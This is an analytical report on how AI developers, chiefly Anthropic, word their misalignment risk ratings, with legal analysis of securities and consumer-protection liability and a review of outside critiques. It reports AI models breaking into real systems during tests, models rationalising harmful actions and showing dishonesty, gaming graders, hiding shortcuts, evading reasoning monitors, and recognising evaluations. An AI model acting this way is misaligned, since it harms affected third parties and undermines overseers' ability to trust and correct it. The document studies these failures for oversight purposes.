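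The leading case on opinions in registration statements is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued the company for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued over the statement of belief.

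The Court held that a sincere opinion doesn't become an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Justice Elena Kagan compared "the coffee is hot", which expresses certainty, with "I think the coffee is hot", which doesn't. If a chief executive says her company's televisions have the sharpest picture available, not knowing that a competitor has just released a sharper one, her statement is false. If she says only that she believes they have the sharpest picture, her statement is true because she does believe it.

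"We believe" doesn't protect everything that follows it. The statement is false if the speaker doesn't hold the belief. It can also contain a factual claim, as when an executive says she believes her company's televisions are the sharpest "because we use a patented technology". If the company doesn't use such a technology, it can be liable for that claim.

A sincere opinion can also mislead by omission. Investors may reasonably assume that a company has looked into a matter before giving its view. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. But investors don't expect every known fact to support an opinion, so a company needn't report that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues approved. Hedges and warnings elsewhere in the document also affect whether an opinion misleads, because the test is how a reasonable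 investor would read the whole document. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anyone.

Applied to AI, the ruling strongly favours "we believe the risk is very low" over "the risk is very low". It also favours developers that explain why they believe this. If a company had run no relevant tests, or most of its safety team disagreed, stating the opinion alone could mislead investors. Anthropic published two critical reviews of its pilot report, which would also be a good legal defence.

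A vague description of risk is easier to defend in court than a number. Suppose a company calls a risk "very low" while its researchers, in emails, estimate it at 1 in 100. A court would have to decide whether anyone could sincerely call 1 in 100 very low. If the company had written "about 1 in 10,000", the emails would come close to proving that it didn't believe its own figure. This comparison wouldn't hurt a developer that publishes its real estimate. But its lawyers may not know what every researcher has written, so they will tend to prefer wording that is consistent with as many of the emails as possible.

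### Why forecasts in a first share sale get less protection

Established public companies have an extra defence for forecasts. Since 1995, a statutory safe harbour has blocked private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement if it came with meaningful cautionary language, or if the investor cannot prove that the company knew it was false. The U.S. Code excludes statements "made in connection with an initial public offering" from this protection. The usual reason given is that investors have no record of public reports to judge a new company's forecasts against, and the company knows far more than they do.

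Amanda Rose, a law professor, doubts that the exclusion helps investors. In a submission to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees these filings, Rose argued that it prevents nearly all public disclosure of management's projections in initial public offerings. A similar effect on disclosure about AI risk would be unfortunate, because the most important safety claims are often about models that don't exist yet.

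Companies selling shares for the first time can still rely on "bespeaks caution", an older doctrine developed by judges. A court reads a forecast together with the warnings around it, and sufficient warnings can keep the forecast from being misleading. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls the doctrine an important line of defence when the statutory safe harbour is unavailable, though standards vary between courts. General warnings that things may go wrong are usually not enough, so lawyers write long, specific lists of dangers, even when they think most of them are unlikely.

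A warning can be misleading if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023, a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a case against Facebook over warnings that someone could misuse its users' data. The shareholders alleged that Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, then dismissed it in 2024 without a ruling. Companies now have good reason to check whether any risk they describe as possible in their filings has already occurred.

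### What Anthropic told investors

The first version of Anthropic's S-1, from October 26, covers both possible dangers and past events. The company warned that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", Nolan reports. It acknowledged that some of its own staff share the concern about existential risk, and it doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic incident. According to Mills, it also admitted that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. It disclosed past behaviour resembling blackmail and break-ins to other organisations' systems during tests.

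The filing is long and specific about what might go wrong but gives little sense of how likely any of it is. Mowshowitz complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary problem. Securities law encourages companies to list risks in detail without estimating their likelihood. Investors can sue over a missing warning, but a company doesn't have to say how probable each risk is, and a statement that something "could" happen is almost impossible to prove false.

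The filing also has a different purpose from a risk report. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI companies need a second prospectus for the public. California's SB 53 partly meets that need. Its definition of damage excludes lost share value, so a collapse in Anthropic's share price wouldn't count as a catastrophe under the law, though it could bring huge claims under section 11.

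In the next fifteen days, Anthropic twice revised a passage about its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which depends on whether AI is helping to double the pace at which models improve. Zinner compared the three versions.

| Date | On noticing an acceleration | On the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | The company "may not identify" one until afterwards | It had designated no current model as exceeding the threshold |
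| November 2 | It had in the past failed to identify one until afterwards | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | The same admission | It had met the threshold because of what it expected |

On November 2, Anthropic changed its description of a failure from one that might happen to one that had happened. A lawyer familiar with the Facebook case would recommend that edit, but a company trying to be honest would make it too. Rijo thought the amendment mainly updated the accounts, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic also rewrote a sentence about its own blind spot. Section 11 applies to the text as it stood when the registration took effect, so Anthropic had a strong reason to correct any weak sentence before then.

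In the more unusual November 10 statement, the company relied on expectations "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its policy allows this, since the threshold applies if the company will "observe or expect" the doubling. Including expectations makes sense because benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time they show faster progress, the research behind it is already over.

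Still, the wording was convenient, because a determination based on expectations didn't call the company's earlier statements into question. In August the company had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and only a day before the determination, the Mythos 5.2 system card had put that model below the threshold. If the company had said in November that its observations met the threshold, readers would have asked when that happened and whether the earlier statements were right.

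Some outsiders thought the existing evidence was enough. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded on November 6 that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR, which had just published an assessment of the company's research, but was giving a personal opinion and hadn't seen the unredacted version. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. So the company's distinction between expectation and observation may well have been accurate.

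Under *Omnicare*, the November sentence is an opinion with a stated basis. That makes it more informative than "we believe we have met the threshold", and it adds a factual claim that somebody could check. If internal documents showed that the company had relied on observed data, that claim would be false. But outsiders can't easily test the forecast itself. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't name the future models or give the expected size or timing of the acceleration.

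### What customers may take for granted

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, applies a third test. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The seller's intentions are irrelevant. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. In 2024, it accused DoNotPay of never testing whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

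Opinions get some protection here too, but the FTC can act if the seller doesn't honestly hold the opinion, misrepresents its basis, or leads customers to take it as fact. This is close to *Omnicare*, except that a court assumes an investor reads the warnings around a sentence in a prospectus, while a customer may see only the claim itself on a product page. A hedge on page 150 of a system card won't necessarily correct the impression that claim leaves.

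The FTC generally doesn't treat complete silence as deceptive, because a seller who says nothing about a subject makes no claim about it. But silence can still be unfair. International Harvester's tractors could spray hot fuel at a driver who opened the fuel cap, and in 1984 the FTC found that the company's silence wasn't deceptive but that its failure to warn adequately was unfair. For a first offence, though, the usual result is an order to change the practice rather than a fine.

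### Four statements, one model

Suppose a large developer gives its model 200 simulated jobs that the model could sabotage, and it sabotages none of them. If the jobs are independent, the developer can be 95% confident that the model would sabotage fewer than about 1.5% of similar jobs. Eight of the developer's ten safety researchers consider the risk of catastrophe tiny, while the other two privately put it at 1 in 100. The developer releases the model. A year later the model, acting on its own, carries out a cyberattack that causes $2 billion of damage.

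The table shows how four possible statements would probably fare. The facts are invented, and real courts could disagree.

| Statement | SB 53 | Section 11, if in an S-1 | Consumer deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our model poses no catastrophic risk" | False, and 200 jobs can't make it reasonable | False, and sincerity is no defence | Deceptive, for lack of a reasonable basis |
| "We believe the risk is very low" | Probably protected as reasonable and in good faith | Safe if sincere and if the testing was what investors would assume | Safe unless customers take it as a fact |
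| "We found no evidence of sabotage in these tests" | True, but misleading if it hides contrary evidence | True, with the same exception | True, but misleading if customers take it as a verdict on the model |
| Silence | A violation in the transparency report, and safe elsewhere | A violation if the risk is material | Rarely deceptive, possibly unfair |

The flat assurance fails every legal test, so the law discourages the crudest kind of reassurance. The statement about tests is the easiest to defend, and it is precise enough for another laboratory to check. But it leaves out the developer's judgement of the overall risk, which is what most readers want to know, and many of them will read "no evidence of sabotage" as "no sabotage".

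That statement becomes much more dangerous if the developer has been selective about which tests to report. Suppose it also ran 20 harder jobs, in which the model sabotaged the work three times, and left them out. The words "in these tests" would keep the statement literally true, but it would conceal the most important result. "We believe the risk is very low" would also be harder to defend, since readers would assume that the results the developer knew about broadly supported its belief.

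A fuller statement would give the developer's estimate, mention that two of ten researchers put the risk far higher, and describe the 200 jobs. It would be hard to call misleading, because readers would have almost no omissions to complain about. But the developer would gain little extra legal protection, since "we believe the risk is very low" would probably have been enough, and critics could quote the estimate and write about the disagreement. The law therefore allows precision but does little to reward it, and most reliably rewards a hedged opinion backed by some testing.

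### When true statements are costly

All of these rules punish statements for being false or misleading. A developer can also get into trouble for statements that are perfectly true.

In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

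US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors to restrict output, and courts generally require more evidence of an agreement than similar behaviour. A developer that calls its own model dangerous and delays it alone hasn't agreed to anything. The legal risk comes from saying it would slow down if others did. Anthropic takes roughly this position in its S-1, where Mowshowitz found that it would pursue most of its plan for pacing AI development only industry-wide. Even a weak lawsuit could make executives more careful about discussing dangers that they and their competitors have in common.

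The government can also punish a developer for its public positions. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to permit every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labelled the company a national security risk. According to Nolan, a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. An appeals panel upheld the department's label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute was about how the government could use the models, not about how risky the company had rated them.

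On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until July 1 (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). If Anthropic's own warnings had prompted the order, developers would have learned that being candid about a model's risks can keep it off the market for 19 days.

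No public evidence shows whether Anthropic's warnings prompted officials to act. The company had warned in April about Claude Mythos's hacking abilities, so they could have. But an executive order that same month sought early government access to leading models, which suggests that officials also wanted to judge the models for themselves. The company was also already in open conflict with the administration. The order may still affect what developers write, because a company that only suspects its warnings played a part has a reason to soften the next one.

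## How have developers' risk ratings changed, and did the words follow the evidence?

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in October 2025, February 2026 and April 2026, then "low" in August 2026. Over the same period, its models became far more capable, and the company found that some had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

| Report | Main models covered | Rating | Main reason for the word |
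|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | "Very low but not negligible" | No sign of consistent dangerous goals, though rare lapses were possible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" | No evidence of dangerous goals, and a close resemblance to Opus 4.5 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" | Better aligned, but much more capable and working more independently |
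| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | "Low" | More uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents |

### The same rating for a stronger model

The second rating, in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), had nearly the same wording as the first. By then, Anthropic's staff were using the model heavily, and it could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, though not fully reliably.

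Anthropic made three main claims about the model's goals. A model trained by its current methods was "relatively unlikely" to have consistent dangerous goals, its tests had found no evidence of any, and Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding them from those tests. Anthropic thought no single claim was enough, but concluded from all three that the chance of such goals was very low. Its case against dangerous behaviour that appears only in particular situations was weaker, and "not negligible" seems to refer mostly to that behaviour.

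The argument relied heavily on Opus 4.6 being similar to Opus 4.5 in training and ability. Customers had used Opus 4.5 widely without any sign that it was consistently pursuing dangerous goals, so Opus 4.6 was probably safe too. This reasoning is reasonable for one small step, but each new model is compared with the last, and many small steps can add up to a large change that no single comparison reveals. Anthropic accepted that the argument couldn't cover all its future models and would fail if a new model were dramatically more capable than the one before.

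Some of the evidence was new. Anthropic had greatly increased its use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks and can learn to earn them by cheating. The company found no significant increase in such behaviour, except that Opus 4.6 was moderately more over-eager when operating a computer through its graphical interface. It also had Opus 4.5 score every training task from 0 to 100 for how strongly the task might encourage a model to seek power, and none scored above 18. These scores were one model's impressions, which the company used because it had no exact definition of the property it wanted to measure.

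When Anthropic issued its February 2026 rating, it also didn't know that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a cybersecurity test the month before. It found the records only in August, among transcripts that its first search had missed. The incident might not have changed the rating, since Anthropic saw no sign that the model had goals beyond its task. But "no evidence" is less reassuring when the search is incomplete, and in February nobody had looked at these transcripts.

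### "Higher than for previous models"

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company said it now gave less weight to experience with older models, because the gap in ability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between earlier releases.

Some of the evidence pointed towards lower risk. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, had improved its monitoring, and had released the model only to a small group of customers. But Mythos Preview was better at getting around restrictions, and earlier versions had in rare cases hidden what they were doing. The company had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these were dangerous yet, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be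 insufficient for more capable future models".

Anthropic's comparison with earlier models is more informative than another "but not negligible" would have been. It shows that the risk had risen and that "very low" covered at least two levels of risk that the company could tell apart. The comparison also ran against Anthropic's commercial interest, because few sellers volunteer that their newest product is their riskiest. But Anthropic didn't say how much the risk had risen. Its statement would fit either a 10% increase or a twentyfold one, as long as the risk remained very low.

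The company had also changed which outcomes it was rating. In February it rated the risk of "catastrophic outcomes" and counted harm from innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. In April it rated the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes", which sounds broader, but it left out innocent mistakes. It also dropped two of February's eight routes to harm, the two involving sabotage at other AI developers and in governments, because so few outsiders had access to the model. Some of these changes could raise a rating and others could lower it, so it is hard to say whether Mythos Preview would have been rated higher or lower on February's terms.

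Anthropic was prioritizing cases in which a model's actions could greatly increase the chance of major harm from future AI. A footnote in the April report gives a rare numerical example, a proportional increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. If that likelihood were 10%, such an action would raise it to at least 15%. The figure describes how bad a successful act of sabotage could be. The term "very low" was meant to convey how likely such an act was, but Anthropic gave no number for that.

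Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected the report. It had originally written that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and that "we have an achievable path to doing so". In the corrected version, it claims only a path to "significant improvement", and only for the kinds of misalignment already found in Mythos Preview. In a second correction, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, had covered one key component of its monitoring system rather than the whole.

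Anthropic listed both corrections on the report's first page. They made the report less reassuring but did not change the rating. The correction about the "achievable path" probably matters more for judging future risk than the choice between "very low" and "low", because the original sentence was in effect a forecast that the company could keep its models safe.

### Why "very low" became "low"

By August, Anthropic had a more formal method. It defined risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misalignment after safeguards have done their work. For each type of misalignment, the calculation is:

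risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The company then adds up three types: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that shows up across many situations, and unknown misalignment confined to a few. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz calls these formulas accounting identities, meaning they are true by definition but useful only if someone can measure the parts. Anthropic estimated the parts in words. It thought, for example, that if widespread unknown misalignment existed, safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting harm.

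According to Mowshowitz, the company's argument led to a risk rating of "very low", but the company chose "low", one step higher, because of increased uncertainty, citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. It added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

That may be a good estimate of likelihood. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the company's arguments are sound and 1 in 100 if they aren't. If there is a 5% chance that they are unsound, the overall risk is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000. If the incidents raise that chance to 10%, the overall risk rises to about 11 in 10,000, even though the risk if the arguments are sound is still 1 in 10,000. In cases like this, losing confidence in an argument for safety should raise the estimate of risk.

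The company may instead have kept its estimate and added a safety margin, as an engineer who believes a bridge can carry 20 tonnes might post a limit of 10. The limit is sensible, but a driver who takes it as the engineer's estimate of the bridge's strength will be wrong. Mowshowitz's account of the August argument includes the words "in an abundance of caution", which sound more like a safety margin than an estimate.

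Anthropic was therefore probably using a likelihood word at least partly to report lower analytic confidence. It could instead have written that the risk was probably very low but that it was less sure of this than before. It did almost exactly that for automated research, where it rated the risk "low" but said, in a statement quoted by Axios, that it was less confident than before. Both sections use the word "low", but only the one on automated research states the loss of confidence separately from the rating.

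Mixing them could mislead readers later. If Anthropic builds better tests, regains its confidence and returns to "very low", many readers will think the models have become safer, when only the tests have improved. If the models instead become more dangerous, the company may still have to write "low", and readers will see no change.

Mowshowitz found a simpler reason for the higher word. Anthropic separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone secretly corrupting a model's training data, as "low". If the overall rating includes this risk, it couldn't have been "very low", because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. If the overall rating excludes it, Anthropic left out a larger risk than the one it rated. Mowshowitz would have leaned towards "medium" but admitted that nobody has strictly defined the difference between these words.

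The August method also makes the new rating harder to compare with the old ones. The pilot report's conclusion was about how likely a catastrophe was, or how much a model added to that likelihood. The August method uses expected harm, which also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths both come to one expected death. A model that could cause a worse catastrophe should therefore get a higher rating under the new method, even if it were no more likely to cause one.

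In the same report, Anthropic also raised its rating for the risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons, from "very low" in February to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It did so because it had discovered that for eleven months some conversations had gone through without the filters meant to block such help. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number at 133 million, all with contractors. Its writer considered this more serious than the misalignment rating that most of the press led with.

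This correction is easier to interpret than the August misalignment rating because Anthropic says in it that the February rating was wrong when published. The company had believed a safeguard was working when, for many conversations, it wasn't. Readers can't tell from the August rating whether the earlier "very low" was also a mistake, or was right until the incidents gave the company new reasons for doubt.

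### The evidence got worse after the rating moved

When Anthropic raised the rating on August 14, it still took a fairly mild view of the cybersecurity incidents. In July, OpenAI had revealed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and reached another company's systems. Anthropic then searched its records and announced its first three incidents on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet, and they seemed to believe that their targets were part of a simulation.

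The August report covers events only up to July 15, so Anthropic could have excluded the discovery by reading that scope more strictly. It let the discovery affect the rating anyway, which counts in the company's favour.

On August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic still blamed "a failure of operational security", but it now also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Its full analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on September 9. Claude had often written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and in July the company had largely taken this at face value. Further experiments suggested that the models were interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. For example, stronger evidence that the environment was real changed Mythos 5's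 behavior little until that evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic admitted that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs on the basis of Claude's own statements, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Disclosing quickly is a good reason for a cautious first announcement, since the company could have reported what the models did without explaining why. Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release testing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

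Anthropic's September text was harsher overall than the August version, even though it replaced "motivated reasoning" with "biased reasoning", which sounds a little milder because a bias can be an innocent error. The company's definition still described models favouring interpretations that justified their actions.

Anthropic said the incidents were more severe than anything it had reported in its system cards but did not represent a new kind of misalignment. The second claim may matter more than the wording discussed above, because the August method puts known and unknown misalignment into separate parts of the calculation. If the incidents count as known misalignment, they raise the expected harm from that type but leave the estimates for unknown types largely unchanged. Yet a model that behaves much worse than its tests predicted is also some evidence that the tests are missing other problems.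 Anthropic partly accepted this when it wrote that its evaluations probably still had gaps.

The September findings weaken one of the August arguments. Anthropic had judged that safeguards were likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment, partly because it monitored its models' reasoning. It tested a new set of monitors that read this reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they treated the model's claims that everything was simulated as true. Other safeguards did better, and the monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

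In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The company still called the 30% rate concerning and warned that simulation results might not carry over to real systems. "Low" could therefore be too generous for Mythos 5 but about right for the models that replaced it, and a single company-wide rating can't easily show that difference.

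### Blunt about the past, vague about the future

Anthropic used its strongest language in October, when it called Mythos 5's conduct during a cybersecurity exercise "a severe form of dishonesty" (*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

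That phrase is far blunter than anything in the four ratings. Anthropic could be blunt partly because the transcripts showed what the model had done, whereas a risk rating is about events that nobody has seen. The company also had less freedom to choose its words, because AISI had already described the incident publicly in August and published its own investigation alongside Anthropic's. Any reader could have compared a gentler account with an independent one.

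Outside pressure doesn't explain all of Anthropic's disclosures. Mowshowitz, who criticises the August rating at length, was grateful for the report because it contained alarming information that the company didn't have to reveal. The missing weapons filters and the errors in training Mythos Preview are examples. Such admissions make the ratings more believable in one way, since a company trying only to reassure people would have left them out. But each one describes something that went wrong while the company was calling the risk "very low" or preparing to, so they also make the ratings harder to accept.

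The admissions often come with reassurances. In April, Anthropic listed its process errors and then said they posed no significant danger at the model's level of ability. In September, it said that the incidents were narrow in scope and that similar behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. These reassurances are judgements, while the admissions are mostly facts, so the two do not deserve equal weight. The reassurances may well be true, though, and leaving them out could make the risk seem greater than it is.

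### How OpenAI and Google put it

OpenAI and Google have described their recent models in other kinds of sentence, which don't translate neatly into "low" or "very low".

| Developer and subject | What it reported | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 report | Misalignment risk is "low" | How low, and whether the word includes a safety margin |
| OpenAI, Astra before release | It could not rule out critical cyber capabilities | How likely the model was to have them |
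| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | About the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests | How safe GPT-6 Astra was |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | No sabotage of safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it | Whether it would behave the same way outside a test |

A developer can say it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability whether it thinks that ability is 2% or 90% likely, so the phrase is almost useless as an estimate. It can still be very useful as a rule for decisions, because it puts the burden of proof on showing safety, so the developer can act without waiting for proof of danger. OpenAI slowed Astra's release on this basis, Axios reported in August.

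The same words can also have no effect. In both its February and April reports, Anthropic wrote that it could not definitively rule out attacks that corrupt a model's training data, but still rated the overall risk as very low. The two statements are compatible, since people can rarely rule out anything completely. But readers can tell from the phrase how worried to be only if the developer also says what it will do as a result.

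Comparisons with an earlier model have a different weakness. They are much less reassuring if the earlier model was itself worse than the ones before it. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. But before GPT-6 Astra was released, outside testers at AISI had found that it carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI's test was narrower than OpenAI's, and AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, so ordinary users would have been better protected.

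OpenAI also disclosed some unflattering results for the new model. In two tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. The system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, also reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and was sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings make the headline comparison less informative, because a model that recognises tests more often could earn the same score as its predecessor while behaving worse in ordinary use.

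A statement that a model is below a capability threshold is about what the model can do, and a very capable model can still pose little risk if it is well aligned and closely monitored. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

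Google's statement about Gemini 4 Argon is the easiest of the four to check in principle, because it describes what happened in particular tests. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), the company said the model did not sabotage safety monitoring, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Estimating the probability of catastrophe from that result would require further arguments, like the ones Anthropic tries to spell out.

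Google also disclosed that, during one training run, it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures are embarrassing and more precise than any of Anthropic's ratings, but they also support Google's existing policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, which probably made them easier to publish.

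## When outsiders checked the reasoning, did it support the stated confidence?

METR reviewed five of Anthropic's risk assessments between October 2025 and November 2026 and agreed with the overall conclusion every time. It was less satisfied with the arguments, and its criticisms generally became more serious as the models improved.

| Review | What Anthropic had assessed | METR on the conclusion | METR on the argument |
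|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | Mostly adequate, though parts might be overconfident |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Several supporting claims were weak without more work |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Agreed | The report's evidence was inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in the July 2026 models | Agreed, as a best guess | Not nearly enough to rule out misalignment with confidence |
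| November 2026 | Automated research by the July 2026 models | Agreed | Anthropic had understated how much its research was speeding up |

The reviews are only roughly comparable. METR had extensive internal data for the November review but relied entirely on the company's own report for the October one, and Anthropic had the right to veto at least two of the five. METR wrote all five, so some of the change could also be due to METR becoming a stricter reviewer.

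### Early agreement

METR graded the issues it found in the 2025 pilot report by how much they affected the conclusion. Minor issues were very unlikely to change the conclusion, significant issues added real uncertainty, and critical issues would probably have changed the conclusion. METR found no critical issues. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of the problems, and the published version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones.

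Some weak arguments supported claims that were probably true. For example, part of Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complicated tasks was that outsiders could trick it with hidden instructions. METR agreed that the model was unreliable but thought that being easy to trick was barely evidence of this, since a capable model can be easy to trick too.

Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so its written reasoning would probably reveal a dangerous plan. METR replied that a model might not need to write anything down to pursue a misaligned goal or realise someone was testing it. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning and thought Anthropic might be overconfident about both the model's behaviour and the monitoring. METR still considered such reasoning unlikely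 to be a serious problem in Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

METR's wording was imprecise too. It agreed in the review's summary that the risk was "low", and later in the same document that it was "very low". Ten months later, Anthropic treated the difference between those ratings as important enough to announce. Because METR used both for the same judgement, its agreement doesn't help readers choose between them.

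In March 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Its main doubt was about Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests for misaligned behaviour. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That was good evidence in March, but Anthropic couldn't have had it when it decided to release the model. The evidence was also incomplete, because nobody had yet found the records of the January break-in by an early version of the model. METR's statement was accurate, since the break-in happened in testing rather than in public use, but the reviewers would probably have wanted to know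 about it.

### Sixteen answers about a junior researcher

METR was much more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. AI that could do research without people might advance dangerous technology, including more powerful AI, faster than anyone could control it.

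Anthropic could no longer settle the question with its usual tests because its models scored too close to the maximum on most of them, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

Staff couldn't give a very low probability. METR found from the list of questions that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. Even if all 16 had chosen that answer, readers would have known only that nobody thought the replacement was more likely than not. METR called this a significant issue and suggested adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people write any percentage.

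The survey's framing may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic put "ASL 4", a level in its policy that calls for stricter safeguards, in the title and told staff at the start that their answers would help rule that level in or out. Employees knew that an alarming answer could create a lot of work for the company. The introduction mentioned both outcomes, so its effect may have been small. The heading above the key question was more one-sided, because it referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might lead people to understate what the model could do, but considered the framing a minor issue overall.

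Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they had meant. It reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or, on reflection, become more doubtful about the model's abilities.

Following up is a sensible way to check whether people understood a question, but contacting only those who gave alarming answers can bias the result even if nobody pressures them. Suppose 4 of 16 employees think the model will probably meet the threshold, 12 don't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. Six employees then give alarming answers: three who are worried and three who misread the question. When the company talks to those six, the three who misread it correct themselves, which leaves three alarming answers. The company misses the fourth worried employee, who ticked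 the reassuring box by mistake, but would find all four if it followed up with everyone.

Pressure could have made the bias worse. METR pointed out that employees may find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five hard to change their minds, but it had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it couldn't rule out subtler influence. It rated the follow-ups as a minor issue.

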